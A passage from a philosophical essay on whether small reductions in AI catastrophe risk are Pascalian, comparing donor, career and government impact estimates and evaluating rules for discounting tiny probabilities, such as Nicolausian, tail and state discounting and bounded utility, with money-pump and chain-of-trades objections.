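| Funder spending $1 billion on AI safety | 1 in 100,000 | The same as for the AI safety donor |
| Government working for a treaty | 1 in 10,000 | The risk is 1%, a treaty would remove a tenth of it, and the government makes a treaty 10 percentage points more likely |

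The pandemic figure appears in *In Defense of Timidity*, a philosophy paper that scales down Kosonen's estimate for a $10,000 donation. The figure is a poor guide to AI risk, though people sometimes use it to show how little a donor can do about existential risk in general. On these assumptions, the same $4,000 reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5,000 times the pandemic figure.

All the donor figures assume that a small gift has a proportional share of the effect of a large one. Greaves and MacAskill defend this assumption on the grounds that organisations working on these risks take donations of any size and would do more if they received more. They also think that the first dollars given to a cause usually achieve more than later ones, because sensible funders start with the best projects. If so, the average effect of the billion is an underestimate for an early donor and an overestimate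 for someone who gives after the best projects are fully funded. The assumption suits research better than it suits a treaty, where half the necessary support may achieve nothing.

The career estimate is hard to reconcile with the estimate for a billion dollars. If one career can lower the risk by 1 in 20,000, it achieves five times as much as Greaves and MacAskill assume a billion dollars would. If a 40-year career costs $10 million in salary and other expenses, a billion dollars would pay for 100 careers, which together would lower the risk by about 0.5%, or 500 times as much as they assume. Part of the gap arises because Greaves and MacAskill deliberately chose cautious figures, and the commenter did say "or less". Still, two guesses that seem sensible and concern the same kind of work differ by a factor of hundreds, so neither is a strong basis for conclusions.

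Even so, people disagree about whether a one-in-20,000 chance is Pascalian. The commenter who gave the estimate thought it was, and said he wouldn't devote his life to a religion for those odds of infinite bliss. Someone replied that nobody would call it Pascalian to enter a lottery at those odds if the prize more than made up for the ticket price. The commenter answered that it depends on how much of your life you have to give up. He thought voting was fine because it takes so little time, and that nuclear policy would be fine as one of several projects but not as a whole career.

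Lewis's *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* is right that voting can be reasonable despite the small chance of changing the result. It estimates that a vote in an election with 10 million voters has at least a one-in-10-million chance of deciding it. If voting takes an hour, and a career lasts 80,000 hours and lowers the risk of extinction by one in 20,000, then an hour of voting is 160 times as likely to make a difference as an hour of the career. The career can still be the better use of time, since extinction is far worse than a bad government. But the fact that voting is reasonable doesn't settle whether someone should devote a whole career to a much smaller chance per hour of making a difference.

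Greaves and MacAskill have also compared existential risk work with wearing a seatbelt or a bicycle helmet. Driving 500 miles or cycling 35 carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to take precautions. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that these precautions require almost no sacrifice, whereas the worry about fanaticism concerns large sacrifices. Wearing a seatbelt is more like picking up a dropped lottery ticket than like moving a charity's budget away from people who need it now.

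Comparisons with ordinary charity have a similar weakness, because the odds of making a difference there are much better. Small contributions to large causes often have no effect. A $25 gift to a bednet charity probably won't lead it to hand out more nets, and a customer who buys one less chicken probably won't change how many the farm raises. But at Greaves and MacAskill's price of 0.025 lives per $100, a $25 gift saves a life about one time in 160. Their figures for AI safety would give the same gift one chance in 4 trillion of preventing a catastrophe.

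### Whether a group may act when its members may not

Funding the same work can therefore count as fanatical for a donor and as ordinary for a state. Suppose everyone ignores probabilities below one in a million, and a government lowers the risk by one in 100,000 by spending a billion dollars on AI safety. The government can count the benefit in full. If 250,000 donors fund the same research with $4,000 each, the total reduction is the same, but each donor lowers the risk by only one in 25 billion and has to ignore that benefit.

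*In Defense of Timidity* argues that any moral duty to put the long-term future first falls on societies, not individuals, because a rich society can make a large enough difference and one person usually can't. Its illustrative threshold is a one-in-a-trillion change in probability, with some leeway for borderline cases. The effect of a $4,000 gift to pandemic prevention is well below that threshold, but the effect of the same gift to AI safety is 40 times above it. With this threshold, whether an individual is exempt would depend on which risk they were thinking of reducing.

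A more general problem is that somebody has to act on society's behalf. A minister who can approve the billion dollars personally makes a one-in-100,000 difference, which is too large to ignore. But if a citizen has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding the election for a party that promises to fund the programme, her vote has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction through it. If she ignores chances that small when she donates, she should also ignore them when she votes. If every citizen reasons this way, the risk of extinction gives none of them a reason to elect the government that is supposed to have the duty.

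Kosonen uses a case about asteroid defences to make a similar argument, which a post on the Effective Altruism Forum titled *Summary* sets out briefly. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and there are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it and a small cost to launch. Say there are a million systems, each with an independent one-in-100,000 chance of success. If all of them launch, the chance that at least one succeeds is

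1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995%.

If each operator ignores chances below one in 10,000, nobody launches and the asteroid hits. Kosonen concludes that people who ignore small probabilities have to consider what the whole group can do. Donors to AI safety should then do the same, and she thinks the difference they could make together with a billion dollars, one in 100,000, is too large to ignore. If people refuse to think as a group, their rule leads to a disaster they could easily have prevented. Either way, she argues, the work should not be dismissed just because one person's contribution is small.

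*Some thoughts on fanaticism* takes the same approach to donations. A $10 gift may make a negligible difference alone, but it could be part of a trillion-dollar effort by humanity that makes a substantial one. Readers raised two objections. The first was that a typical donor has hardly any influence over what other donors do, whereas a driver who skips the seatbelt on one short trip will probably skip it on others, so it makes sense for her to consider all her trips together. The second was that it is unclear who belongs to the group. One reader asked whether it should include the people creating the danger. The author suggested counting everyone who takes the same action, but admitted that this was still vague.

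A commenter on *Summary* objects that no donor actually has an option with the group's chance of success. If nobody else is going to launch, the operator of one defence system has only a one-in-100,000 chance of stopping the asteroid, whatever a million operators could have done together. This is a good objection to treating the group's probability as your own. But it leaves people who ignore small probabilities with no explanation of why anyone should launch. Someone who reasons by expected value has one, since a one-in-100,000 chance of saving billions of people is worth a small sacrifice.

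Thinking as a group also doesn't oblige anyone to pay muggers. Many separate attempts to stop an asteroid are more likely to succeed than one, because each has its own chance of working. But a mugger either has magical powers or he doesn't, so a million people paying him are no more likely to get what he promises than one person is. Kosonen makes this point about Bostrom's mugger. Similarly, a LessWrong reader of Thornley's post argued that the worry about mugging disappears when many tiny actions add up to a large change in the probability of catastrophe.

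AI safety work is somewhere between the asteroid defences and the mugger. More researchers can examine more systems and find more faults, so their efforts add up to some extent. But those efforts share some large uncertainties, such as whether advanced AI will be dangerous at all and whether current research methods will still work on it. If a research programme has a 1% chance of being relevant, extra staff can't raise its chance of success above 1%. This limit matters much less than it does with the mugger, because 1% is 100 trillion times the probability that Bostrom's Pascal gave to the mugger's promise.

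Groups can also make their members' choices matter more. If 250,000 donors each pledge $4,000, and the billion dollars is spent only if everyone pays, any donor can stop the programme by dropping out. Once the others have signed, the last donor's $4,000 lowers the risk by one in 100,000. Taxes solve the problem differently, by not leaving the decision to individuals.

### Actions that might raise the risk

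All these figures hold only if the work helps. A commenter on Thornley's post pointed out that the stranger in the alley can only make heads more likely or do nothing, whereas an attempt to prevent an AI catastrophe might help cause one. Many people who work on AI safety think that some respected projects in the field are making things worse, though they disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that anyone considering the work should take this into account. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the same worry about policy when they warn that restrictions could backfire.

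What matters is therefore the net difference, or the chance of preventing a catastrophe minus the chance of causing one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a billion-dollar programme lowers the risk by one in 100,000 and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The net reduction is

(0.6 − 0.4) × 1/100,000 = 1 in 500,000.

If the programme were as likely to harm as to help, the net reduction would be zero, and if it were more likely to harm, it would be worse than doing nothing. In the example of Options S and C, C would save fewer present lives than S if its chance of helping were below about 56%.

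Tarsney raises the possibility that history is so sensitive to small events that every choice has a substantial chance of preventing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of causing one. Suppose the baseline probability is 1%, and that buying a coffee changes the future enough to redraw the outcome at the same odds. There is then a 0.99% chance that the coffee prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and a 0.99% chance that it causes one. Buying the coffee is not a good way to reduce the risk, even though it is about 200 times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as the commenter estimates a career in AI safety to be. So Thornley's advice to look at your chance of averting doom works only if your chance of causing it is much smaller.

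Greaves and MacAskill reply to a related worry, that nobody can know whether their actions will turn out to be good in the very long run. They accept that trivial choices have huge unforeseeable effects, but they think these cancel out when we compare the expected value of our options, because we have no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad. They think funding AI safety is different because it might make AI safer, as intended. They consider it too pessimistic to say that the funding is no more likely to help than to make things worse.

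That is a reasonable default, but it only shows that the net difference is above zero. A programme with a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm meets their standard, but its net effect is one fiftieth of what it would be if it were certain to help. This discount probably varies a great deal between projects. It should be small for asteroid detection, which is unlikely to raise the risk of an impact, and larger for a policy that could shift AI development to less careful companies. The same problem applies to more powerful actors, since a government that can lower the risk by one in 10,000 if it chooses well can probably raise it by about as much if it chooses badly.

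## Rules for discounting small probabilities

Once someone has estimated how much an action would change the probability of a catastrophe, they still have to decide how much weight to give a very small change. Expected value gives it full weight, but philosophers have proposed several rules that give it less. A choice between two options shows how these rules differ. The first option is certain to save 10,000 lives. The second has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives and otherwise saves nobody, so its expected value is 10⁻⁹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁷ lives, 1,000 times that of the first.

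The table gives the value of the long shot under each rule. It uses one in a million for rules that require a threshold, and a ceiling of 10¹² lives for bounded utility.

| Rule | What it leaves out | Value of the long shot | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Nothing | 10,000,000 lives | Long shot |
| Nicolausian discounting | Outcomes below the threshold | 0 | Sure option |
| Tail discounting | The best and worst outcomes, up to the threshold at each end | 0 | Sure option |
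| State discounting | States of the world below the threshold | 0 | Sure option |
| Bounded utility | Value above the ceiling | 1,000 lives | Sure option |
| Normalcy-based discounting | Outcomes that would need a special explanation | 0 or 10,000,000 lives | Depends on why the chance is small |
| Knowledge-based discounting | Outcomes you know will not happen | 0 or 10,000,000 lives | Depends on what you know |

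The results depend on the threshold as well as the rule. Monton's threshold is about one in 2 quadrillion, so he could not ignore a one-in-a-billion chance, which is about 2 million times larger, and the long shot would come first. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* describes a similar choice between two charities. One would certainly save 1,000 lives by preventing malaria, and the other would fund research on a mythical substance, with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. Monton could ignore that chance because it is below his threshold.

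### Why anyone would ignore a small probability

People often ignore small risks. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith describes noticing while cooking that he is missing an ingredient. He might wonder whether the shops are open, but he wouldn't seriously consider that he might kill someone on the short drive there. One could regard ignoring such risks as a shortcut that a perfect reasoner wouldn't take.

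Smith thinks discounting small probabilities may belong in the theory of rational choice itself, because it lets people combine two common views. Many people think that no number of mild headaches is as bad as the death of an innocent person, and that it is fine to drive to the pharmacy for a friend's headache. If every headache counts equally, someone who reasons by expected value can hold the first view only by treating a death as infinitely bad. But then any chance of causing a death is infinitely bad too, and nobody should drive to the pharmacy for a headache. Someone who may ignore the tiny risk of a fatal accident can hold both views.

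In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton argues that people who never ignore small probabilities will, in some situations, needlessly and almost certainly end up "poor and on death's door". Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, imagines Satan offering Pascal a coin toss every 50 years. Heads would bring humanity bliss until the end of the universe, and tails would bring everyone on Earth 50 years of agony. The coin is so biased that even after 20 million tosses, which would take a billion years, the chance of a single head is one in a googolplex (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰). Pascal accepts because Satan promises a thousand googolplex happy planets for heads.

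Pascal's choice undermines a standard defence of expected value, which is that following it is overwhelmingly likely to give the best results over many choices. In his case, following it is overwhelmingly likely to give terrible results. The defence also gives little support to taking the long shot, since someone would have to take it about 700 million times to have an even chance of succeeding once. Monton's own objection to expected value is that "you only live once", and that the theory gives too little weight to how a person's life actually goes. This objection is more persuasive for people's choices about their own lives than for a government's choices, which affect many people's lives.

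The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2023) argues on his blog that the St. Petersburg paradox survives even if the game stops after a fixed number of tosses, so it supports Monton's case for discounting without relying on an infinite series of prizes. Suppose the prizes are happy days of life, starting at one and doubling with each toss, and a decade of torture is as bad as a million happy days are good. Each toss adds half a day to the expected value, so by that measure a game with slightly more than 2 million tosses would be worth the torture. The player would have only about one chance in a million of winning enough days to make up for it.

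Monton thinks we must set small probabilities to zero, because if we only reduce them, a large enough prize can always make up for the reduction. Suppose someone squares the probability of success before multiplying it by the prize. The long shot is then worth 10⁻¹⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 0.01 lives, far less than the sure option. But if the prize rises to 10²³ lives, the long shot is worth 100,000 lives and ranks first again. Squaring is a simple example of risk-weighted expected utility, Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that this theory does not prevent fanaticism unless value also has an upper limit.

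N. J. J. Smith defends a weaker claim than Monton's. According to Kosonen, he thinks people may rationally round small probabilities down to zero but don't have to, because decision-making is a practical activity and so nobody can demand infinite precision. Martin Smith also argues only that people may ignore small risks, and leaves open whether they may follow expected value instead.

Another motive for discounting small probabilities concerns where they come from. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* starts from the point that a probability can combine doubt about which model is right with the chances each model gives, as the minister's 0.3% estimate of AI risk did. A one-in-a-billion estimate may mostly reflect a slight doubt about whether one has the right model. Someone who couldn't tell a one-in-a-billion doubt from a one-in-a-trillion doubt has little reason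 to let it outweigh 10,000 lives. This is a good reason to distrust a mugger's odds, but not the odds in a lottery, where the number of tickets is known.

### Nicolausian discounting

The simplest form of Nicolausian discounting is to remove every outcome whose probability is below a chosen threshold, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and then calculate the expected value as usual. The long shot is left with only the outcome in which nobody is saved, so its value is zero.

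Choosing the threshold is partly a matter of judgement. Monton holds that people can choose their own. Kosonen finds this less reasonable in ethics, where the question is which option is better, than in choices about one's own life. Martin Smith suggests inferring the threshold from particular judgements. If you are sure that it is rational to keep your wallet when a stranger threatens to start a nuclear war unless you hand it over, your threshold must be above the probability that he is telling the truth.

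Even with a threshold in place, the simple rule fails in an ordinary lottery. Suppose a fair lottery has ten million tickets, and drawing ticket number n saves n people. The lottery has a 99.9% chance of saving more than 10,000 people and saves about 5 million on average, so it is clearly better than the sure option. But each ticket has a one-in-ten-million chance of being drawn, which is below the threshold of one in a million, so the simple rule discards every outcome and leaves nothing to evaluate.

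Whether a threshold rule lets us ignore a danger can depend on how we group the possibilities. In Martin Smith's example, he wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in its walls. Half of those have blue asbestos and half have brown, and the two kinds are equally harmful. If the threshold is one in 15,000, he can ignore blue asbestos and brown asbestos, since each has a probability of one in 20,000. But he can't ignore asbestos as a single risk, since its probability is one in 10,000, so whether he may drill depends on whether he counts the two kinds separately.

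One remedy is to treat outcomes of equal value as a single outcome. This works for the asbestos case, but not for the lottery, where every ticket saves a different number of people. Another is to lower the threshold until some outcomes are above it. That helps with ten million tickets, but not when the possibilities are continuous. In Kosonen's example, a dart could land at any point on a board, and each point is worth a different amount. The chance of hitting any exact point is zero, so every outcome falls below any threshold above zero.

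*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests merging neighbouring outcomes before discounting. If the tickets were grouped into blocks of 1,000, each block would have a one-in-10,000 chance and would not be discounted. This is sensible as long as the outcomes in a block are similar. But if the last ticket saved 10¹⁶ people, merging it with the 999 before it would bring that prize back into the calculation, so the rule also needs a standard for how similar outcomes must be to count as neighbours.

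Chad Lee-Stronach proposes ignoring an outcome only if it is much less probable than some other outcome. Since the tickets in a fair lottery are equally likely, the rule ignores none of them. But Martin Smith points out that if we divide the possibilities finely enough that they are equally likely, the rule never ignores anything.

Anyone who uses a threshold also has to decide what period it covers. The risk of a crash can be too small to count for a single flight but large enough to count across an airline's whole schedule. Similarly, 10,000 independent long shots, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of success, would give about a one-in-100,000 chance of at least one success. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Kosonen quotes, thought we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when we will take it very many times or when it may affect a very large number of people. On that view,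 the long shot would count even if it came up only once, because of the number of people it could affect.

The same question arises when a risk is spread across many people. In another of Kosonen's cases, someone who fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration poses a negligible risk to each person but will probably hit somebody.

### Tail discounting

Another way to repair Nicolausian discounting is to ignore unlikely outcomes only until their total probability reaches the threshold. With ten million tickets and a threshold of one in a million, you would ignore ten tickets. Pruss (2022) objects that this rule doesn't settle which outcomes to ignore. In the version of the lottery with one enormous prize, the lottery is worth about 5 million lives if the ten ignored tickets include the one that saves 10¹⁶ people, and about a billion if they don't.

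Tail discounting ignores unlikely extreme payoffs except to break ties. As Beckstead and Thomas define it, a payoff is in the right tail if the chance of getting that payoff or a better one is below a threshold, and in the left tail if the chance of getting that payoff or a worse one is below the threshold. All other payoffs are normal, and the better option is the one with the higher expected value when only normal payoffs count.

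In the lottery, this means setting aside the nine best and nine worst tickets, since the chance of drawing one of the best nine is nine in ten million. The remaining tickets still save about 5 million lives on average, even if the top ticket saves 10¹⁶. The long shot's only good outcome is in the right tail, which is set aside, so the sure option ranks higher.

Tail discounting is attractive mainly because it doesn't require anyone to decide how finely to divide outcomes. Splitting a payoff into many slightly different versions makes no real difference, because the test adds up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as good or at least as bad. It also works for continuous possibilities, such as a random length of extra life between zero and one year. Its users still have to choose the threshold, the period and a ranking of outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas regard it as a cleaned-up version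 of Monton's proposal and an extreme form of Buchak's theory, but don't endorse it because they think it makes people implausibly timid.

Tail discounting applies to the probability of an outcome, however the outcome comes about, so it doesn't exclude small changes to large probabilities. Suppose humanity already has a 99% chance of surviving to enjoy 10¹⁶ future lives, and a programme would raise that chance by one in a billion. Neither survival nor extinction is in a tail, because their probabilities are about 99% and 1%. Someone who used either tail discounting or simple Nicolausian discounting would count the programme's benefit in full and rank the programme above saving 10,000 people for certain.

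### Discounting states instead of outcomes

People who want to ignore that kind of programme need a rule about states of the world. A state is a way the world might be that, together with your choice, determines the outcome. Only three states matter in this example.

| | Humanity survives either way (99%) | Humanity survives only with the programme (one in a billion) | Humanity dies out either way (about 1%) |
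|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 10¹⁶ + 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Programme | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 0 |

Under state discounting, you assume that no state with a probability below the threshold will occur and then compare expected values. Here that removes the middle column. The sure option is 10,000 lives better in both remaining columns, so it ranks first. Kosonen notes that state discounting naturally captures the idea of ignoring very small changes in probability rather than very small probabilities. It therefore suits someone who objects to AI risk work on the grounds that one person can make only a tiny difference.

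When someone discounts improbable states, their choice depends on which outcome each option gives in each state, not just on each option's chances. They would take the long shot in Tarsney's table, where the two states are nearly equally likely and so neither is discounted, but would ignore the decisive state in the voting example.

Grouping is a problem here as well, because we can divide any state into smaller ones until they all fall below the threshold. Kosonen considers grouping states by the value of their outcomes, so that the colour of a stranger's coat doesn't create a new state. But the groups then depend on which options we are comparing. If a third option's outcomes differ in value between two halves of a state, adding that option splits the state, and each half may be below the threshold even though the whole was above it. Someone who discounts states has to decide in advance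 whether to compare options two at a time or all at once. Kosonen finds that either choice conflicts with basic principles of consistent preference.

### Bounded utility

Someone can also avoid fanaticism without changing any probabilities, by setting a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. With a limit of 10¹² lives, saving 10¹⁶ people counts as saving 10¹². The long shot is then worth 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000 lives, a tenth of the sure option's value.

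Value can level off gradually instead of stopping at a hard ceiling. With a hard ceiling, saving one more person would count in full just below it and for nothing just above it. With a gradual limit, saving n people could, for example, be worth C × n / (C + n), where C is the ceiling. Saving 10,000 people would be worth almost exactly 10,000, and saving 10¹⁶ would be worth 99.99% of the ceiling, so the comparison gives the same result as with a hard ceiling.

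Beckstead and Thomas think that perhaps the most natural reason to refuse the devil's later offers of more years at slightly worse odds is that value has an upper limit. If a life of a billion years is already nearly as good as a life can be, a life of ten billion years is hardly better, so it isn't worth even a small extra risk.

Standard axioms for expected utility also support a limit on value. One of them, Continuity, requires that if a great prize is better than a modest one, and the modest one is better than nothing, then some small enough chance of the great prize is worse than the modest one for certain. If value has no limit, a St. Petersburg game can have infinite expected value. Any chance of playing it, however small, also has infinite expected value and beats the modest prize, which violates Continuity. Anyone who defends expected utility with these axioms is therefore committed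 to bounded utility.

Monton rejects a ceiling on value for ethical reasons. He argues that we can always add more people to the calculation, and that their wellbeing matters however many others already exist. This is a strong objection when other people's lives are at stake, but it seems much less troubling to say that one person's extra years eventually stop adding much.

Bounded utility doesn't require a probability threshold, and its verdicts don't depend on how we divide up the possibilities. But someone has to set the ceiling, and that choice matters as much as the threshold does for the other rules. At any ceiling above 10¹³ lives, the long shot beats the sure option. Kosonen warns that a very high ceiling can still lead to choices that seem fanatical. We must also decide whether the ceiling applies to everything good in the world or only to what the choice adds. If it applies to everything,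 and the world is already close to the ceiling, even saving 10,000 people would count for very little.

### What is normal and what is known

Martin Smith thinks probability is the wrong test for deciding which risks to ignore. He imagines a death lottery, in which somebody draws a ticket from a barrel and an innocent person dies if it is the marked one. With enough tickets, the risk is lower than the risk of killing someone on a drive to the pharmacy. If holding the lottery provided painkillers slightly more cheaply than the pharmacy, someone who ignored both risks would have to prefer the lottery. Smith would drive to the pharmacy for a friend's headache, but he would not hold the lottery, however many tickets it had.

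He argues that a death on the drive would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes, a driver who lost consciousness or someone running into the road. Drawing the marked ticket would not, since it could come up just as easily as any other. He therefore proposes ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, and using probability only to weight the outcomes that remain.

To make this precise, Smith gives each possibility a degree of abnormality. The most normal have degree 0, the next most normal have degree 1, and so on. The degree of "one or the other" is the lower of the two possibilities' degrees. Some ticket has to come up in a lottery, so "one ticket or another" has degree 0. The tickets are equally normal, so each of them also has degree 0, and nobody may ignore any of them. The ten-million-ticket lottery therefore keeps its full value. Splitting asbestos into blue and brown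 doesn't make the danger disappear either, because at least one colour must be as normal as asbestos itself.

On Smith's approach, whether to take the long shot depends on why its chance is one in a billion. If a fair draw among a billion tickets decides whether the 10¹⁶ people are saved, success would be normal, and the long shot is worth its full 10⁷ lives. If success depends on a stranger having the powers he claims, it would need a remarkable explanation, and we may ignore the possibility. This explains why a mugging seems different from a lottery with the same odds and prize. But the approach does not prevent fanaticism about the lottery, however small the chance of winning.

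The rule requires choosing a degree of abnormality as the threshold and ranking possibilities by how much explanation they would need. It also gives odd results when there are many separate risks. Smith imagines a damaged building whose roof will fall if any one of 20 supports fails. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the roof has about an 18% chance of falling. But the failure of at least one support is no more normal than the most normal single failure, so the rule might allow a resident to ignore the danger. Smith leaves this problem open. He adds that discounting by probability does no better, because someone can list the different ways the roof might fall as separate outcomes, each below the threshold.

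Under knowledge-based discounting, a related idea that Kosonen describes, you maximise expected utility on the assumption that everything you know is true. If you know that the stranger has no magical powers, his promise counts for nothing, however large it is. Many philosophers deny that you can know before the draw that a lottery ticket will lose, and on that view a long shot decided by a fair lottery is not discounted. This rule has no numerical threshold, but it requires an account of what people know. People who disagree about a danger will often disagree about whether anyone knows it won't happen.

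### Rare gains and rare losses

In the reverse case, where lives are lost instead of saved, a government can accept the certain loss of 10,000 lives or run a one-in-a-billion risk of losing 10¹⁶. The expected loss from the risk is 10⁷ lives, so a government that maximizes expected value would accept the certain loss.

With a threshold of one in a million, someone who uses Nicolausian, tail or state discounting would ignore the risk and take it. These rules treat rare losses like rare gains, and Beckstead and Thomas's definition of tail discounting uses the same threshold at both ends. The rules would also work with different thresholds, so a cautious government could use a lower one for losses, as safety regulators do when an accident could kill many people. But it would need a reason for treating a life lost differently from a life not saved.

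Normalcy-based and knowledge-based discounting also apply the same test to gains and losses. Under normalcy-based discounting, the government may ignore the risk if the disaster would need a special explanation. Under knowledge-based discounting, it may ignore the risk if it knows that the disaster will not happen.

Bounded utility is different because the ceiling on gains and the floor on losses are separate choices. If losses have a floor of 10¹² lives, the risk counts as a loss of 1,000 lives, and the government should take the risk. If there is a ceiling but no floor, the risk counts as a loss of 10⁷ lives, and the government should accept the certain loss. Beckstead and Thomas find a floor especially implausible, since each additional year of suffering seems just as bad as the one before.

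Whether a ceiling on value is enough to limit the loss from extinction depends on the starting point. If we start from an empty world and count the good lives in it, extinction gives the future a value of zero, so the loss can't exceed the ceiling, even if there is no floor. If we start from the future we expect and count every missing life as a loss, we need a floor to limit the loss.

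## Where the discounting rules fail

The rules for discounting small probabilities can all justify refusing to pay Pascal's mugger, but philosophers have used test cases to find problems with each in other situations. The table lists five properties we might want in a rule and the rules that lack each one.

| What we might want | Rules that fail |
|---|---|
| The ranking stays the same when someone divides one danger into several | Nicolausian and state discounting, and tail discounting if its user judges each day separately |
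| Nobody who follows the rule pays for something they could keep for free | Nicolausian, tail, state and knowledge-based discounting |
| A much bigger prize can make up for a slightly lower chance of getting it | Nicolausian, tail and state discounting, and bounded utility |
| The rule rejects long shots whatever the baseline probability | Nicolausian and tail discounting, and bounded utility |
| Preferences never run in a circle | State discounting, if its user compares options two at a time |

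Expected value with no upper limit on value favours long shots by design, and people who follow it can also end up paying for something they could have kept. Normalcy-based discounting is hard to place in the table because how it treats a small probability depends on why the probability is small.

### Dividing one danger into many

Suppose the risk of human extinction over the next century is 1%, spread evenly over its 36,525 days. The risk each day is about 2.7 in ten million. A minister who ignores probabilities below one in a million, and decides each morning whether to pay for that day's safeguards, will never pay. If ministers reason this way for 10,000 years and the risk stays the same, humanity has about a 63% chance of dying out. Tarsney connects this problem with his own objection to anti-fanaticism, since many small risks, each reasonable to ignore, can add up to near certainty.

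The minister can also end up ignoring the 1% risk by dividing it among causes, as with blue and brown asbestos. She might list 20,000 equally likely ways for extinction to happen, which differ in who built the AI, what it did and when. Each has a probability of one in 2 million, so she ignores them all, even though the total risk is still 1%.

Tail discounting handles the list, but its results depend on the period considered. If the minister judges each day separately, extinction is in the tail and counts for nothing, but if she considers the whole century, extinction has a probability of 1%, well outside the tail, and one day's safeguards count in full. Under state discounting, she ignores one day's safeguards even when she considers the whole century, because the state in which they make the difference has a probability of 2.7 in ten million. To avoid this, she would have to decide on the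 whole century's safeguards at once.

A sensible fix is to set the period in advance and treat all routes to extinction as one outcome, but outcomes that differ slightly in value are harder to group. Beckstead and Thomas imagine an even chance of ten more happy years. Those years could go in a million slightly different ways, each with a probability of one in 2 million. Someone who counts each way separately and ignores it as too improbable will prefer one extra minute of life for certain. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties doesn't help, because the extra minute means there is no tie.

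### Money pumps

In a money pump, someone makes a series of choices that each look right at the time but together leave them paying to keep something they already had. This happens even if they foresee every choice. Kosonen thinks this may be the hardest problem for every version of the view that we should ignore probabilities below some threshold. An outcome's probability can be above the threshold on its own but below it when the outcome also depends on another chance event.

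Suppose a minister ignores any chance below one in a million. A rescue programme will go ahead only if two fair coins both land heads, and it will then save 10,000 people for certain. If both coins land heads, someone will offer to swap it for a programme with a two-in-a-million chance of saving all 8 billion people alive. That chance is above her threshold, so she will value the new programme at 16,000 expected lives and accept.

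Before the coins land, the long shot has a one-in-2-million chance of succeeding, because it also needs two heads, so she ignores it. She values the original programme at 2,500 lives, a quarter of 10,000, but knows she will swap it away if she gets the chance. If someone offers to block the swap in exchange for 1,000 lives, she will accept. However the coins land, the outcome is 1,000 lives worse than if she had declined the swap and kept the original programme.

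She is vulnerable because her preferences violate Independence, one of the axioms of expected utility. It requires that if one option is better than another, a chance of the better option is better than the same chance of the worse one. Bounded utility satisfies Independence, so people who follow it are not vulnerable to this money pump.

Knowledge-based discounting runs into a similar problem. In Kosonen's example, Ticket A pays a great prize for guessing all seven lottery numbers, and Ticket B pays a modest prize for guessing at least five. You hold B. You know that A will lose but don't know that B will, so you value only B. If you later learn that you guessed five numbers, you will be offered a swap of B for A. You will want to accept, because you will no longer know that A will lose. But today A seems worthless to you, so you pay to prevent the offer. A government that claims to know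 that AIs will not escape human control is in a similar position if it can't rule out an incident that would destroy that knowledge.

One way for the minister to avoid this problem is to decide before the coins land that she will refuse the swap. She could have a law passed to bind herself. But after two heads, she would be turning down the option that her own rule ranks first.

Few people offer ministers such swaps, so the practical danger is small. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Kosonen quotes, made a similar concession about a related argument concerning beliefs. He thought the exploitation matters because it reveals a contradiction. The minister contradicts herself by planning around a long shot she considers worthless while knowing that she will later choose it.

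### A long chain of good trades

The devil's offers from earlier also create a difficulty for people who reject fanaticism. Start with 10,000 lives saved for certain, and suppose each trade multiplies the number of lives by ten and cuts the probability by 1% of its current value. Each trade looks excellent. After 1,375 of them, the probability is

0.99^1,375 ≈ 0.000000996,

which is just below one in a million, and the prize is 10^1,379 lives.

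Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three options, and they find all of them unpalatable. You can refuse at least one of the trades, which they call timidity. You can accept every trade, which they call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. Or you can deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

A tail discounter with a threshold of one in a million accepts 1,374 trades and refuses the next one, however large its prize. By then she has exchanged 10,000 certain lives for a chance of barely over one in a million. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that no threshold seems to rule out all the objectionable long shots without also ruling out acceptable ones. Someone who caps value at 10¹² lives stops after eight trades, when the chance of success is still 92%.

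The threshold also produces strange choices about losses. Someone who ignores losses less likely than one in a million would rather run a 0.99-in-a-million risk of human extinction than a 1.01-in-a-million risk of a single death.

Refusing on principle to accept a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize is harder than it looks. Beckstead and Thomas start with a raffle that has a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. Suppose we upgrade the machine to save 10,000 lives, but it now malfunctions one time in a hundred and saves only 999. That seems much better. Each further upgrade multiplies the usual number by ten and lowers the number saved after a malfunction by one. After 1,000 upgrades, a malfunction saves nobody, and the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives. If every upgrade is an improvement, this must be better than the original 10% chance of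 saving 1,000.

These arguments need prizes far larger than anything the real world could offer. If the chain has to end at 10¹⁶ lives, each of the 1,375 trades can offer only about 2% more lives for a 1% cut in probability, and turning that down is ordinary caution. Even with Bostrom's 10⁵² lives, each trade offers about 8% more. The paradox is therefore a stronger objection to a universal rule of rationality than to a rule for a government whose stakes have a known limit.

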